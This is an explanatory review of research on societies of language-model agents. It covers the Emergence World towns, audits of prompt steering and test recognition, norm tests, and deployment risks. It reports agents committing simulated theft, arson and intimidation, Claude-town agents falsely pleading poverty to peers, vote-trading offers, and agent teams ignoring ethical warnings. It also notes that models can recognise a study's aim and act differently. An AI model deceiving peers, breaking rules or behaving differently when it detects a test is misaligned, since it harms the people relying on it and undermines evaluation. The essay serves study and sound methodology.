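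The researchers centred the embeddings on each topic before mapping them. This removes much of the difference between topics, which favours the main conclusion, so the map alone can't show that topics matter little. The style ratings are better evidence. A change in style also may not change decisions. In Qian's debates, a hostile tone altered the messages but rarely the choices. Builders who mix models still have reason to check whether one model determines the tone of the others.

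### Five towns with the same rules

Simulated societies have grown since Smallville, which had 25 agents. In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, which placed up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft. The agents took up specialised roles, and a religion spread among them. The runs lasted about four hours, or 12 days of game time.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran the towns in *Emergence World* for 15 days of real time. Each town has more than 40 places, live news, New York's weather and over 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places, such as research tools at the library. Each of the ten agents has a name, a personality and a role, and starts with three credits. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. To earn them, agents present their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

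The agents also govern the town. A proposal passes when 70% of them support it, and it can add a law, create a tool or remove an agent. The written rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have working tools for all three, and using them carries no automatic penalty.

Akkil and colleagues ran four towns, each on a different model, and a fifth on a mixture of the four models. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World*, and the proposal counts for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Gizmodo.

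| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 27% rejected | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | Two proposals, no votes | 0 |
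| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most voting of any town, with approval near 55% | 15 |

The crime totals need to be read with care. The Grok and Gemini towns each averaged about 46 crimes a day, although the Grok town has the worst reputation. For the mixed town, the company reports 352 crimes, while Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 to individual agents. Their count by agent lists 28 fires set by one agent, Flora, but their account of the episode gives 56.

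The 98% approval rate in the Claude town looks like rubber-stamping, as Emergence AI remarks. The voting rule may have contributed to it. The proposer counted as one vote in favour, and a proposal passed as soon as it had six more, so a popular one could pass before agents with doubts had voted. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal.

### Why agents died

The table shows no link between crime and death. All ten agents survived in the town with the most crimes, and all ten died in the town with only two. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin studied the published logs before building their own version of the town. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the agents in those logs appeared to have died from lack of energy, not from crime, and that some died with unspent credits that could have paid for a recharge.

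Their own version had the same problem. In the first trial runs, every agent ran out of energy, so the researchers added paid work. In the next set of runs, agents worked but still stopped recharging. The software blocked every crime in three of these towns, but one of the three still collapsed, with three agents left. The researchers then added low-energy warnings and an automatic recharge for any agent that still had credits. After that, all five crime-free towns remained stable.

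Survival here therefore depended on remembering a routine chore over a long run, and a small change to the harness could supply that memory. Whether an agent survived is weak evidence of how much it values staying alive. In Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape study, by contrast, the agents faced the danger directly.

Agents can also die by being voted out. Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". One vote can't establish a general tendency, but it is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive at any cost.

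### What the prompts supplied

Emergence AI stresses that the town as a whole had no goal. The individual agents did have goals, though mostly vague ones. Every prompt ended with the aim to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", with no weights for the different parts. Each role also had a "north star", and several of these suggested behaviour that might otherwise look spontaneous.

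Flora's role was to push for taxes and penalties until doing nothing became expensive. In the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day, and it passed. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history and create rituals. In the mixed town, Lovely built a five-column brick monument to dead agents. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontation was one of the suggested methods.

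The prompt was also ambiguous about crime. It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues wanted these tools to create moral dilemmas, but a model that treats the town as a game could just as easily read them as permitted moves that come with a warning.

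But agents in all five towns had the same roles and tools, so the wording can't explain the differences between towns by itself. The risk researcher, Kade, committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok town and in none in the Claude town. The model clearly affected how an agent responded to the same invitation. The prompts did differ in one line, which named the model the agent ran on. Removing that line would rule out the possibility that agents were acting out their model's reputation.

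### How agents changed in the mixed town

In the mixed town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. For each model, the table compares the share of its agents' actions that were crimes in the mixed town with the share in the town where every agent ran on that model.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
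| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of those around it. They suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents.

Grok's roles could also explain its lower crime rate in the mixed town. There, it ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In the Grok town, it ran all ten roles, including Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later found that Anchor committed about 90% of the crimes in one set of their own Grok towns. If a few roles also accounted for much of the crime in the original Grok town, assigning them to other models would have lowered Grok's rate without any influence from peers. But the Anchor role alone isn't enough to produce a high crime count, since Anchor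 ran on Gemini in the mixed town and committed only three crimes. Two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

Kade accounts for the change in Claude, having committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed one. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, 1,826 actions would include no crimes about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone don't show that Kade changed. The circumstances are more informative, because all three crimes came on day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade intimidated Flora and then stole from it twice.

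Emergence AI takes this as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But nobody had burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade had nothing to retaliate for there, and the same disposition could produce both results. To distinguish retaliation from learned norms, a builder could add one scripted arsonist to a Claude town. If only the arsonist's victims commit crimes, and only against the arsonist, they are retaliating. If they also rob agents who have done nothing to them, they have learned something more general than retaliation.

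Crime in the mixed town levelled off. According to Emergence AI, this happened when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues, however, suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint.

### Enforcing the rules

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to see what enforcing its rules would do. They couldn't get the original software, so they worked from the published prompts, roles and logs. Their version had ten agents, 39 tools and runs of two or three game days. All agents ran on Grok 4.20, because the model in the original Grok town was no longer available. The researchers adjusted the town until it turned violent like the original, partly by making crime more rewarding. They then did 79 main runs in four studies, publishing each study's plan in advance.

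The software enforced the rules either by blocking crimes or by penalising offenders if another agent reported the crime and the report was proven. Proof came either from witnesses, who succeeded only some of the time, or from a digitally signed record of every action, which always confirmed a true report. The table shows totals from five three-day runs for each condition.

| What followed an attempted crime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
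|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 191 | 39 |
| Penalty if witnesses proved it | 267 | 18 |
| Penalty if the signed record proved it | 260 | 9 |
| The software refused it | 0 | 0 |

Refusal stopped every crime by design, but Anchor still made 36 of the 37 blocked attempts. Penalties were followed by more crime overall, although the other nine agents committed less. Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so.

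In the next study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. Over five two-day runs, agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

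Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that penalties don't deter an agent whose role calls for conflict. In its reasoning, Anchor did treat reports as further conflict, but it could also expect to gain more influence from crime than it lost. The researchers estimate that an act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was at most about 69 points. Even if every report had been proven, victims would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain. Switching off the effects of influence made no clear difference to crime, which favours the role as the explanation. None of these runs shows how Anchor would respond if the expected penalty outweighed the gain from crime.

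In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. No crimes occurred when the host was honest. A cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. A record that every organisation checked for itself prevented all of this. The researchers had programmed both the cheating and the checks, so that result follows from the design, but the agents' response does not. Agents in the other two organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation.

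The three researchers disclose that they also designed the technology behind the shared record. Someone who runs an entire simulation doesn't need it, because an honest central host did equally well. The useful lesson for such a builder is that the harness, not a rule in the prompt, should block any action that must never happen.

### Do the towns reveal values?

The Claude town is the best evidence that values affected the agents' behavior. Its agents never used the criminal tools, although they had the same tools, mixed signals and need for credits as agents in the other towns. A lack of competence can't explain this, since stealing takes a single command.

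But this restraint did not extend to what the agents told one another. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against the record of payments. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits and begged for one while holding some, the most of any town. The count is high partly because the Claude agents survived longer. They had 15 days to send such messages, while the Grok agents sent four in about four days. Many of the 18 were also the same plea sent to several neighbours. Even so, agents that never used a tool labelled "illegal" did deceive one another through ordinary speech, which had no such label. Training may have made them more reliable at avoiding acts described as crimes than at being honest.

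Agents' talk could also make a town look worse than it was. Agents in the Grok town offered to trade votes about 25 times, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such deals across all five towns, and no completed bribes.

The repeatability of the towns' results is also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each configuration several times with similar overall outcomes, but they give figures for only one run of each. Five runs by Hyland-Wood and colleagues under identical rules, with penalties and a signed record, produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Akkil and colleagues also describe their five outcomes as attractors, but they gave each town a different label. To show that a town has an attractor, they would need to start it from different conditions and find that it keeps reaching the same outcome.

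The researchers chose cheaper models for these long runs rather than each developer's best, and they warn against using the results as a ranking. A more capable model might remember to recharge, but it might commit either more crimes or fewer. The design also made crime and begging useful, because agents constantly lost energy, credits were scarce and the criminal tools worked.

The AI Village lacks that artificial economy. AI Digest has run it since April 2025 with frontier agents from several developers. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the agents as sharing a chat, using the real internet and working on real-world goals. Those goals are broad and shared, so the agents still have to decide what counts as progress and who does what, but outsiders and real websites can obstruct them in ways that a scripted town can't. Failures there are harder to attribute to game mechanics such as a punch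 button or an energy meter. They are also harder to explain, because there is no second Village where the same agents had a different goal or different agents had the same goal.

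## Testing whether an emergent behaviour is real

Suppose ten purchasing agents buy flour in a simulated market. One mill delivers late, and within a week no agent will buy from it. The builder, who wrote nothing about boycotts, reports that one emerged. At least four ordinary explanations could also account for this. The role prompt may have included a line about valuing reliable suppliers. The model may have recognised a reputation game from its training data and reproduced the usual outcome. All ten agents may be copies of a model that avoids late suppliers anyway, so each would have stopped buying without hearing from the others. Or another model, acting as narrator, may have written that the whole town had turned against the mill.

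The builder can test each explanation by removing the suspected cause and running the market again. Published studies have often left such causes in place.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for the audit's six criteria. The table shows how many studies met each one, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

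| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Persuasion and debate | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, traits or role | 85.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | What one agent does can affect another | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Minimal control | Prompts contain no push towards the behaviour under study | 46.7% | 5.9% | 37.5% |
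| Unawareness | Models can't infer the study's aim from its prompts | 37.7% | 23.5% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% | 38.9% | 0% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and only 14 met all six. Failing a criterion doesn't make a finding false, since a study can have clean prompts and fail only on realism, because its researchers compared the results with a mathematical model. The profile criterion is lenient. Ten copies of one model pass it if each has a job title, so a high score on it does little to rule out that the agents agree because they are the same model.

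The 5.9% for debate is one study out of the 17 whose prompts the auditors could assess. Six language models assessed the prompts, and a study failed if at least three models found steering. The models disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra clearing one of the 17 studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash clearing 14. Gemini also agreed least with human judges on a separate sample of 33 simulations (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, against 0.46 to 0.61 for the others), which favours the stricter count. But the human judges also found that the models tended to mistake ordinary personality descriptions for steering. In addition, a debate prompt often has to assign an agent a side. This is harmless if the claim is about which arguments win, but it would invalidate a claim that the agents became polarised on their own.

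Eight of the ten open-ended societies had usable prompts. Seven of those eight met the unawareness criterion, perhaps because a town without a task has no famous result for the models to guess. Only three avoided steering the agents. The suggestive roles in Emergence World are an example of such steering.

To test whether models were unaware of a study's aim, the auditors gave the same six models each study's instructions and asked them to infer the aim. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Older models, such as GPT-4o, had scored 50.8% in an earlier check, and the auditors conclude that models get better at recognising a study's aim as they improve. That is plausible, but the earlier check covered a different set of 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the change in studies. Running old and new models on the same prompts would show how much comes from the models.

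### Removing the instruction

The auditors also reran five published experiments. One simulated the spread of fake news. Its prompt mentioned human confirmation bias and included the instruction "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". The auditors ran 30 agents for 20 rounds with and without this passage. An average of 56.1% of agents believed the news at the end when the prompt included the passage, compared with 32.8% when it didn't.

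The auditors write that the effect "largely collapsed", which is strong wording for a fall of about two fifths. A third of the agents still believed false news without any instruction to be biased. The agents' reasoning changed more clearly. They had repeated the passage as their reason for believing the story, but once it was removed they often called for independent verification. They also rejected scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds in nearly every run.

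Another experiment passed a message along a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt asked each agent to relay it "as accurately as possible", and the messages stayed close to the original. When the auditors removed those words, the meaning drifted faster. They found no significant difference (*P* = 0.079) between these chains and others in which agents had to be as inaccurate as possible, but that is weak evidence that the two kinds of chain behave alike. Both reruns used versions of GPT-3.5, so the size of these effects may differ in current models.

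### Hiding the experiment

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people adjust their friendships until they are balanced, as in the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In a 2024 experiment on this theory, three agents read who liked whom and then chose a new opinion of each other agent, either positive or negative. When the auditors repeated the experiment, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The auditors then built a version in which agents had to work out the relationships from conversation and describe their opinions in their own words. Only 34.4% of those groups ended up balanced. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

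This redesign changed several things at once. Agents that don't know who dislikes whom lack the information they need to restore balance, whether or not they recognise the theory. The measurement also changed, because a program now classified each written opinion as positive or negative and could count a polite description of an enemy as friendship. The auditors tested some of the changes separately. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference, while adding personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points and hiding the theory lowered it by 26. Recognition is therefore a likely cause, but hiding the theory also hid the information about who disliked whom.

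In their rerun of a herding experiment, agents switched answers less often when they had to infer their peers' views from a conversation than when the prompt stated how many peers had chosen each option. A similar doubt applies here, because a conversation gives less certain evidence of a majority than a stated count does.

One of the five effects persisted when the auditors reran the experiments. In the original version of this experiment, a simulated social network, newcomers chose friends after reading how many friends everyone already had, and a few agents became very popular. In the rerun, the auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer talk to every existing member before choosing. The distribution of friendships had much the same shape in both versions. The original study had failed three of the six criteria, so failing them is a reason to rerun an experiment but doesn't determine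 whether the effect will persist.

Recognition is also central to a dispute over the naming game, in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether they resembled a known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a name after a success. Fewer predicted that a whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that an observer can't tell whether the agents reached agreement spontaneously or recalled published results.

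In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that every model they tested responded as if it had a single partner. If agents had simply followed the advice to stick with the first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would not have agreed. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which of several equally good names an agent picks, or explain why some groups later dropped one name for another.

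The reply is convincing about which name wins, because no textbook contains that answer. It matters less for whether a group converges at all, since the prompt already rewards agents for matching. Recognition is a bigger problem in experiments like Heider's, where the literature predicts a particular result. A model may also name a theory when asked but not use it while playing, so the builder has to hide the cues and see whether behaviour changes.

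Disguising a known experiment can be difficult. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual symbols will hide a game's structure, and they suggest inventing a new game. The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data stops around 1930. Heider's theory can't be in that data, but the model's behaviour may be a poor guide to what a current model would do.

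### When a narrator writes the events

In some simulations, a language model also decides the outcomes of the agents' actions. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced Concordia, a software library that calls this model the Game Master, after the role in tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. An agent writes what it is trying to do, and the Game Master decides whether the attempt succeeds and writes what happened. The agents then receive observations based on that account.

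A purchasing agent might write that it warns the other buyers about the late mill. If the Game Master replies that the warning alarms everyone, that alarm enters all ten agents' records. Their boycott may then look like a collective decision even though the Game Master largely made it for them. A Game Master trained on fiction may also tend to produce events that make a good story.

Little research measures this problem directly. The closest is *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), which used the board game Diplomacy because its rules can run as ordinary software. An agent played the game inside a language model that predicted what would happen, and the researchers then replayed the same orders in the rules software. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, plans looked more successful inside it than they turned out to be. Its predictions helped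 the agent choose between moves mainly when it knew what everyone else would do. The model was therefore weakest at predicting how other players would behave, which is what a social simulation is about. Diplomacy's rules can expose this error, but there are no such rules for checking a simulated outcome like a mill's reputation.

Checking each event before it takes effect is a partial safeguard. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) added a component to Concordia that tests whether an event fits the chosen action and the agents' recorded beliefs and desires. This can catch events that make no sense, but it will usually miss a narrator's bias, because the events a biased narrator writes are mostly plausible.

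A builder can also shape the result by adjusting the scenes until the expected effect appears. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Concordia to recreate classic psychology experiments. In one, a participant does a dull task and then receives a small payment to tell someone else it was enjoyable. The researchers gave some agents reasoning steps to follow in order, based on a psychological theory, such as looking for conflicts between their attitudes and actions and then choosing a way to resolve them. These agents changed their attitudes much as people had in the original studies, while agents without the steps never did.

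Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the simulation by hand repeatedly to get stable results. At first, for example, every agent began the day in the same café, which clashed with some of their personalities and created an unintended conflict, so they let each agent start somewhere that suited its character. They describe these changes openly and consider them part of the method, because the changes reveal conditions that the original theories left unstated. That is a reasonable use of a simulation, but citing the result as evidence that language models change their attitudes spontaneously would be a mistake, because only the plain agents bear on that question.

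*AgentDynEx* (2025) warns that too much structure suppresses the behaviour a builder hopes to see, but that without any structure, agents may chat endlessly or go off script. One workable division is for code to decide everything governed by a rule, such as payments, deliveries and who received which message, while the narrator only describes the results.

The same caution applies when a model observes other agents. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of agent societies, describes one called TerraLingua, in which an "AI Anthropologist" documents and interprets the other agents' culture. Its notes may help a researcher find patterns in a long record. But a model asked to describe a culture will probably describe one even if there is none, so the researcher still has to check that each pattern appears in the log of actions.

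### Three tests for a norm

If the boycott passes these checks, the builder may want to call it a norm, meaning a rule the agents hold one another to. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm.

The test of regularity is whether agents behave more alike over time. In the market, more and more agents would have to avoid the late mill.

To test for social maintenance, the builder removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the boycott continues and never depended on those means, it isn't a norm. Anagnou and Salge compare such behaviour to animals in a dry landscape all drinking at the only water source. A boycott by ten copies of one model would fail this test if each copy would stop buying after late deliveries regardless of what the others did.

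The last test is whether other outcomes were possible. The builder runs the market many times from similar starting points and checks whether some groups settle on a different rule, such as giving a late mill a second chance. High-speed trading fails this test because the pressure firms put on one another to trade faster always leads towards the highest speed that technology allows. Pricing algorithms in one simulated market passed it. They learned to punish price cuts, and they settled on a range of different prices across 1,000 runs with the same setup.

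Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to Zhu and colleagues' conformity experiment, in which models adopted a wrong answer that scripted participants had given. They count the result as a regularity because the model moved towards the group. This is generous, since only one participant was a live model, so there was no population whose members could become more alike. The experiment clearly fails the test of social maintenance, because the other participants were scripted text that could not react or penalise anyone. Anagnou and Salge call the result an emulated regularity, a habit that people once enforced among themselves and that the model reproduces without enforcement.

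To test whether conformity could become a norm among agents, a builder would put the same models in several live groups where they can penalise dissent. Some groups might come to insist on agreement while others tolerate argument. If every group insisted on agreement, the more likely explanation would be a bias the models already had.

If the builder switches off penalties halfway through a run, the agents still remember the earlier ones, and Anagnou and Salge still count a habit as a norm if it continues in the same group after enforcement ends. The builder therefore also needs runs with no penalties from the start. If an alternative outcome occurs in 5% of runs, a set of 20 runs has about a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Group size can also change the conclusion. In the naming game, when large enough groups agreed, they always settled on the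 same word.

### Changes that should make no difference

A behaviour can pass all of these tests with one version of the prompt and disappear with another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

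With GPT-5.2, pairs given the persona as bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the persona written as a paragraph. The same change produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A builder who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves had little effect on GPT-5.2, so it is hard to guess in advance which details matter.

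Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a prompt's wording from changes to the simulated situation. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, they slightly increased how often agents started out connected to others who shared their opinion. The share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks also vary in how often like-minded people are connected, so the result indicates where a claim about echo chambers holds. Prompt formatting, such as a bulleted list, has no counterpart in society, so a finding that depends on it is about the software.

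One proposed audit starts from a written claim. The researcher lists the changes to test, marks which ones represent real social conditions, and decides beforehand what results would mean the claim still holds. The researcher then judges the claim to be robust, limited to a certain scope, dependent on the implementation, or undecided. An exploratory study needs only a modest audit, a causal claim needs a more thorough one, and policy advice needs the most thorough.

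Nobody can test every detail on every model, so Ye and colleagues advise testing the details most likely to affect the claimed cause, then listing what remains untested. A more basic limit is that robustness tests can't reveal that a behaviour is dictated by the prompt. Any faithful rewording of an instruction to show confirmation bias will still contain that instruction. When the PIMMUR auditors paraphrased the prompts in the fake news experiment, the gap between the versions with and without that instruction remained.

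### Writing the simulation down

Other researchers can run these checks only if they can rebuild the simulation. Modellers who use conventional programmed agents have long described their work with a template called ODD, which includes the equations or rules for each agent's behaviour. A language-model agent has no such rules to print. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, proposed an extension that adds five blocks:

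| Block | What the researcher records |
|---|---|
| Architecture | What agents remember, what they can do and how they communicate |
| Identity | The exact text of each persona, where it came from and whether it changes |
| Model settings | The version and settings of every model, including any that judge or classify |
| Each model call | What goes into the prompt, in what order, and how the software turns the reply into an action |
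| Validation | The number of runs, the controls and the comparisons with people or other models |

The record of each call also includes how the software handles replies it can't read. If it silently replaces unreadable votes with random ones, for example, some of the group's apparent disagreement will come from the software.

To show that such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 24 agents and two names. In their baseline and in six variants that changed details such as the order of past rounds, the groups settled on the name M in 30% to 55% of 20 runs. Chance could explain these differences. The original paper also states that the model should predict a player's choice as an outside observer, but a reader can easily miss this instruction. When Downes and colleagues left it out in another variant, so that the model answered as the player,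 all 20 groups settled on M, and they did so three times faster.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations, none of which fully specified its main model call. Of the items on building prompts and reading replies, 77% were "undetermined". The item scores imply that about 43% were missing altogether and 34% were only partly described. Of the papers to which the item applied, 93% did not report the rate of unreadable replies. These numbers come from a single coder. Nobody has yet shown that the template helps people rebuild a simulation correctly, though it would at least make clear which details are missing.

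### When the subject is the AI system itself

Many researchers run agent societies to learn about AI, not to imitate people. *Conversable Complexity* reviews several such projects. For example, a company that plans to deploy ten identical purchasing agents needs to know what those agents will do, whether or not human buyers would do the same. The PIMMUR auditors agree and don't apply their principles to studies of this kind.

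The simulation therefore doesn't need to be realistic in the sense of matching human data, or to use varied profiles if the deployed agents will all be alike. Agreement between copies is then a finding about the product rather than an artefact, although it still isn't evidence that the agents influenced one another. Interaction and memory need to work as they do in the real system.

Minimal control still applies to any claim that a behaviour arose without instruction. The auditors' own reasoning supports this, because they describe minimal control and unawareness as ways to tell whether a behaviour came from the agents or from outside. If the deployed agents will have the same suggestive prompt, the builder should keep it in the test and report that it causes the behaviour.

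Unawareness also still matters, because a model that recognises a famous experiment may act differently in the test than it would in a real purchasing department, where nothing resembles that experiment. But if the deployed agents would recognise the same situation, their recognition is part of the system, and preventing it would make the test less accurate.

### A checklist

For the flour market, the builder could work through the checks in this order:

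1. Before the first run, write down the claim, whether it concerns people, a model or a particular system, and what result would count against it.
2. Delete every line that names or hints at a boycott, including lines in tool descriptions and status reports, and run the market again.
3. Give the prompts to several models outside the simulation and have each guess the aim and the expected result. If they guess correctly, change the setting so that the familiar result would be wrong, and see whether the agents still produce it.
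4. Let ten agents experience the late delivery without any contact with one another. Only the difference between their behaviour and the group's can come from interaction.
5. Repeat the run with a different model and with a mixed group.
6. Have code decide deliveries, payments and who hears what, and count refusals to buy from the action log. If a narrator has to decide anything, replay the same actions with a different one.
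7. Change the persona format, the order of instructions and the display of past events one at a time, on at least three models.
8. Before calling the boycott a norm, run the market without any rewards or penalties between agents, then run the full version about 60 times from similar starting points.
9. Publish the exact prompts, model versions, settings, rules for reading replies, failure rates and number of runs, along with a list of the checks left undone.
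10. Limit the claim to the models, wordings and group sizes that produced the behaviour.

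## Judging and reducing the risk in deployed systems

A company about to deploy ten purchasing agents can't guard equally against every problem seen in simulations. A risk deserves more attention if different teams have found it with different models and tasks, and more still if it has appeared in a working system. By that standard, the best-supported risk is that agents break rules nobody wrote down. There is also good evidence that a group can judge differently from its members, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. Unwanted cooperation between automated systems has happened outside simulations, though in few documented cases. Many other behaviours, such as the biased portfolios of Okawa's investment advisers, have each been seen only in one team's simulations.

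### Rules that nobody wrote down

Besides goals, Huang and colleagues blurred or removed constraints in *AM-Bench*, such as which sources an agent could open, and scored each run against the original rules. Compared with full instructions, unclear or missing constraints lowered the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of runs that kept to the rules by 73.0 points. When goals were unclear, most runs kept to the rules, but many never finished. A company that counts only finished tasks would therefore notice a vague goal much sooner than a missing rule. The size of the drop in rule-following depends on the set-up, because the researchers deliberately put restricted tools within the agents' reach.

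In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents can overlook what a single agent catches. They simulated a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. Its ten business problems came from cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. For comparison, the researchers gave a single agent the same request and a list of the consultancy's roles.

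A model judge scored each proposal for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. On adherence, lone agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a scale from 1 to 7. Some lone agents had refused the job, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

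The transcripts suggest why. Managers split each job into parts, and any constraint they didn't write into a part tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics. When other agents emailed their concerns, colleagues ignored the messages and later stopped writing to them.

Shen and colleagues also had teams and lone agents write software for a news site and an intensive-care unit. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than lone agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

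| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Intensive-care treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap between teams and lone agents nearly disappeared on two tasks. On the third, both improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored low on its own. A company therefore can't assume that its team of agents will behave worse than one agent, or that a better model will fix the problem if the team does behave worse.

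### Groups that judge differently from their members

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas in which breaking a rule would bring a larger benefit, such as pushing one person to save five. Each model rated the harmful choice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups tried to reach a consensus over six rounds of discussion, and then each copy gave a private rating.

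In personal dilemmas, where one person harms another directly, models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone. The effect was 0.594 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If a lone model gave a rating of 5 or more half the time, an agent in a group would do so about 64% of the time. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many. Estimates by model ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted clearly only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

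In one published discussion, two agents considered a dilemma in which an enemy will take both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one. The agents first rated the parent's choice 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and finally both settled on 5. Averaging their opinions would have kept the ratings between 2 and 3, but each agent praised the other's reasons and raised its own rating.

The group prompt may have caused part of the shift, since it set consensus as the goal and invited agents to adjust their opinions. The lone models also answered only once, and Hao and colleagues' reruns showed how often agents change an answer when they just get another turn. A fairer comparison would let a lone model reconsider for six rounds.

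The reason for the shift is also unclear. In human groups, a similar shift seems to come from greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues report that their groups of models became more impartial overall, meaning they showed more equal concern for everyone. But in the results for each model, none of the six became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less impartial.

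*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) avoided the difference in prompts by also telling lone models that they belonged to a group and should consider other agents' responses, though they received none. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated 90 moral statements 12 times each, alone and in groups of six that spoke in turn for four rounds. The groups' first answers matched the lone answers, so any later difference arose during the discussion.

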